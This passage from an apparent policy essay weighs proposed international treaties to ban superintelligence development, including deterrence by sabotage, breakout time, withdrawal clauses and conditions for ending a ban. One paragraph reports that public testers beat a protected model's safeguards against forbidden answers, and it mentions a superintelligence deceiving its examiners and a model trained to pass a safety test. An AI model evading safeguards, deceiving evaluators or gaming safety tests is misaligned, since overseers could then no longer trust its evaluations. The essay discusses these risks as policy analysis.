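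The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks this is far too late, since some people expect a recursion to reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the recursion taking months or years, and that vague threats can still deter. For example, the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid.

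MIRI seems to be right about the small steps. AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, and no government has publicly treated that as grounds for sabotage.

Escalation is the most serious worry about sabotage, but sabotage may also only delay a project. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the wargames that MIRI describes, the two sides sabotaged each other constantly and both continued their projects. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* likewise argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective.

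RAND researchers quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. If failure means losing 1 unit of value and success means gaining 100, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 1%. Rivals could deter a government that reasons this way only by threatening something much worse than the loss of the project, which means war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the danger to grow if companies learn to resist sabotage, because missiles would then be the only threat left.

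Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM may not stop a determined state, but say it would still make that state spend heavily on protection, reveal its intentions and give others time to respond. They also argue that most of these dangers come from the race, and would be worse if nobody had discussed the rules. That is a fair defence of discussing red lines, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

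A treaty like MIRI's would set its limits much earlier, on the number of chips and the size of training runs, which inspectors can measure. It would also let a government prove it was keeping the rules before a nervous rival attacked. The treaty and deterrence approaches overlap, since MIRI's draft relies on the threat of attack as a last resort, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to inspections.

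Other strategists would try to make governments less afraid of coming second. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, but it seeks to avoid disrupting American progress, so it is no substitute for a ban.

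### Breakout time and the fate of the chips

How much a treaty must rely on force depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that leaves would need to build what the treaty bans. American officials estimated that the 2015 nuclear deal increased the time Iran would need to enrich uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete, and the reactor never ran. But Iran had only stored its surplus centrifuges, so it could restore enrichment capacity after the deal broke down. In 2023 an American defence official estimated the breakout time at about twelve days.

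MIRI's draft would leave AI chips running under supervision, which gives a much shorter breakout time than destroying them would. By MIRI's figures, a country with a million H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit, in about 12 days if it could link them all together. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them.

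A decade would give sanctions time to work. Dismantling would also simplify inspections, because any large group of AI chips would be illegal and inspectors would not have to find out what it was computing. But people would lose most of the AI services they already use, the owners would lose hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the treaty would have much less to offer new members. Scher and colleagues choose monitoring for these reasons, but admit that it may not be the best balance.

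With a breakout time of days, however, nothing in the treaty except force would work fast enough. The draft lets the council cap chip production so that countries can't stockpile, but that does nothing about the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters.
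- New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.
- Countries could put their main clusters in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty.

Nobody has yet built the first two at this scale, and the third would require a host that both powers trusted. But if the chips stay in service, a treaty probably needs at least one of the three.

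### How a country leaves

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised their "supreme interests". They must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. Only North Korea has used this clause.

In early 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect two North Korean sites that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. That March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the decision in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its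 notice period in 1993.

The Security Council imposed no sanctions over North Korea's nuclear program until the country tested a bomb in October 2006. The sanctions haven't made it give up its weapons. The United States and some other governments still don't accept that North Korea validly withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their objection has made no practical difference.

To prevent a repeat, MIRI's draft would require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The country would still face force if it later tried to build a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond the historical precedents they found. A country that leaves because it wants to build a superintelligence is unlikely to surrender its chips first, so the clause would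 mainly serve as a warning to everyone else.

Finke, writing in July 2026, recommends requiring only four months' notice to leave the treaty. He imagines that a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. He thinks members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country. The fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre was about four months, so a longer notice period could let it overtake them. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% of which had shorter notice periods.

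The two periods differ because Finke wants to protect members from an outsider, while MIRI wants to protect everyone from the member that leaves. Finke also assumes a limit high enough that an outsider would need a whole frontier data centre to reach it. Under MIRI's limit, a thousand chips in an existing building would be enough, so four months would be far too long to keep members ahead. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because governments have used such clauses controversially. In 2002, for example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, because it wanted protection from terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles.

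### When a ban should end

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specified what would have to be true before the whole treaty ended. He therefore compares possible conditions for lifting limits on AI. He gives the most weight to accuracy, meaning that a condition is met only when the danger has really fallen. He gives less weight to how much freedom the condition leaves each government, how easily everyone can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

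| Condition for lifting the ban | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Safety progress, judged by experts or tests | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

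A fixed term is simple, but the ban would end on schedule whether or not AI had become safe. Companies that expected the ban to lapse would also spend its last year preparing to race.

Experts could do better, perhaps by judging whether the ban would make extinction within 25 years substantially less likely. But a government might disagree with them because it cares more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or because it is more cautious than they are, and it would not want a panel to decide for it.

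Measurements of progress in safety can mislead, though they sound more objective. Finke describes a study in which testers spent some 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers from a protected model. None got past the protections on all ten test questions, but when the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A government that had relied on the private test would have been badly wrong about the protections. That test also concerned misuse by people, not a superintelligence that might try to deceive its examiners. Finke also considers mathematical proofs of safety, but many developers think these are out of reach. Another option Finke considers is a full account of the internal features that produce a model's answers, but researchers have no agreed way to tell when such an account is complete.

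Finke recommends a compromise. The ban would run for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for lifting it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the ban for two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to research on the ozone layer before a protocol set binding limits two years later. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for lifting them until later.

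If the ban had an end date, a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition for doing so and wait for the ban to expire. By then, better training methods could have made a dangerous system far cheaper to build. Keeping the limits in force until members agreed to lift them would be safer, although some governments might then refuse to sign.

MIRI's draft works that way and has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban only after researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to prepare for decades. They also warn that AI systems capable enough to solve the safety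 problem might be too dangerous to trust, in response to some people's hope that AI could do the research much faster.

Others want a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar's bill would have no end date, and Finke cites Aguirre's view that people should never develop certain levels of AI. If there is no condition for lifting a ban, companies can't lobby for a weak condition or train a model to pass the test. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such condition either, but biological weapons were never expected to cure disease or make people rich, as superintelligence is. If safe superintelligence became possible, a permanent ban would deny people those hoped-for benefits for no good reason, and governments would face growing pressure to break it.

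The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the members end any treaty, even a permanent one, if they all consent. If a treaty says nothing about withdrawal, a single member generally can't leave unless the members meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A government might still try to justify leaving by claiming that circumstances had changed fundamentally. Finke thinks the most likely grounds for that claim would be that a country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members had.
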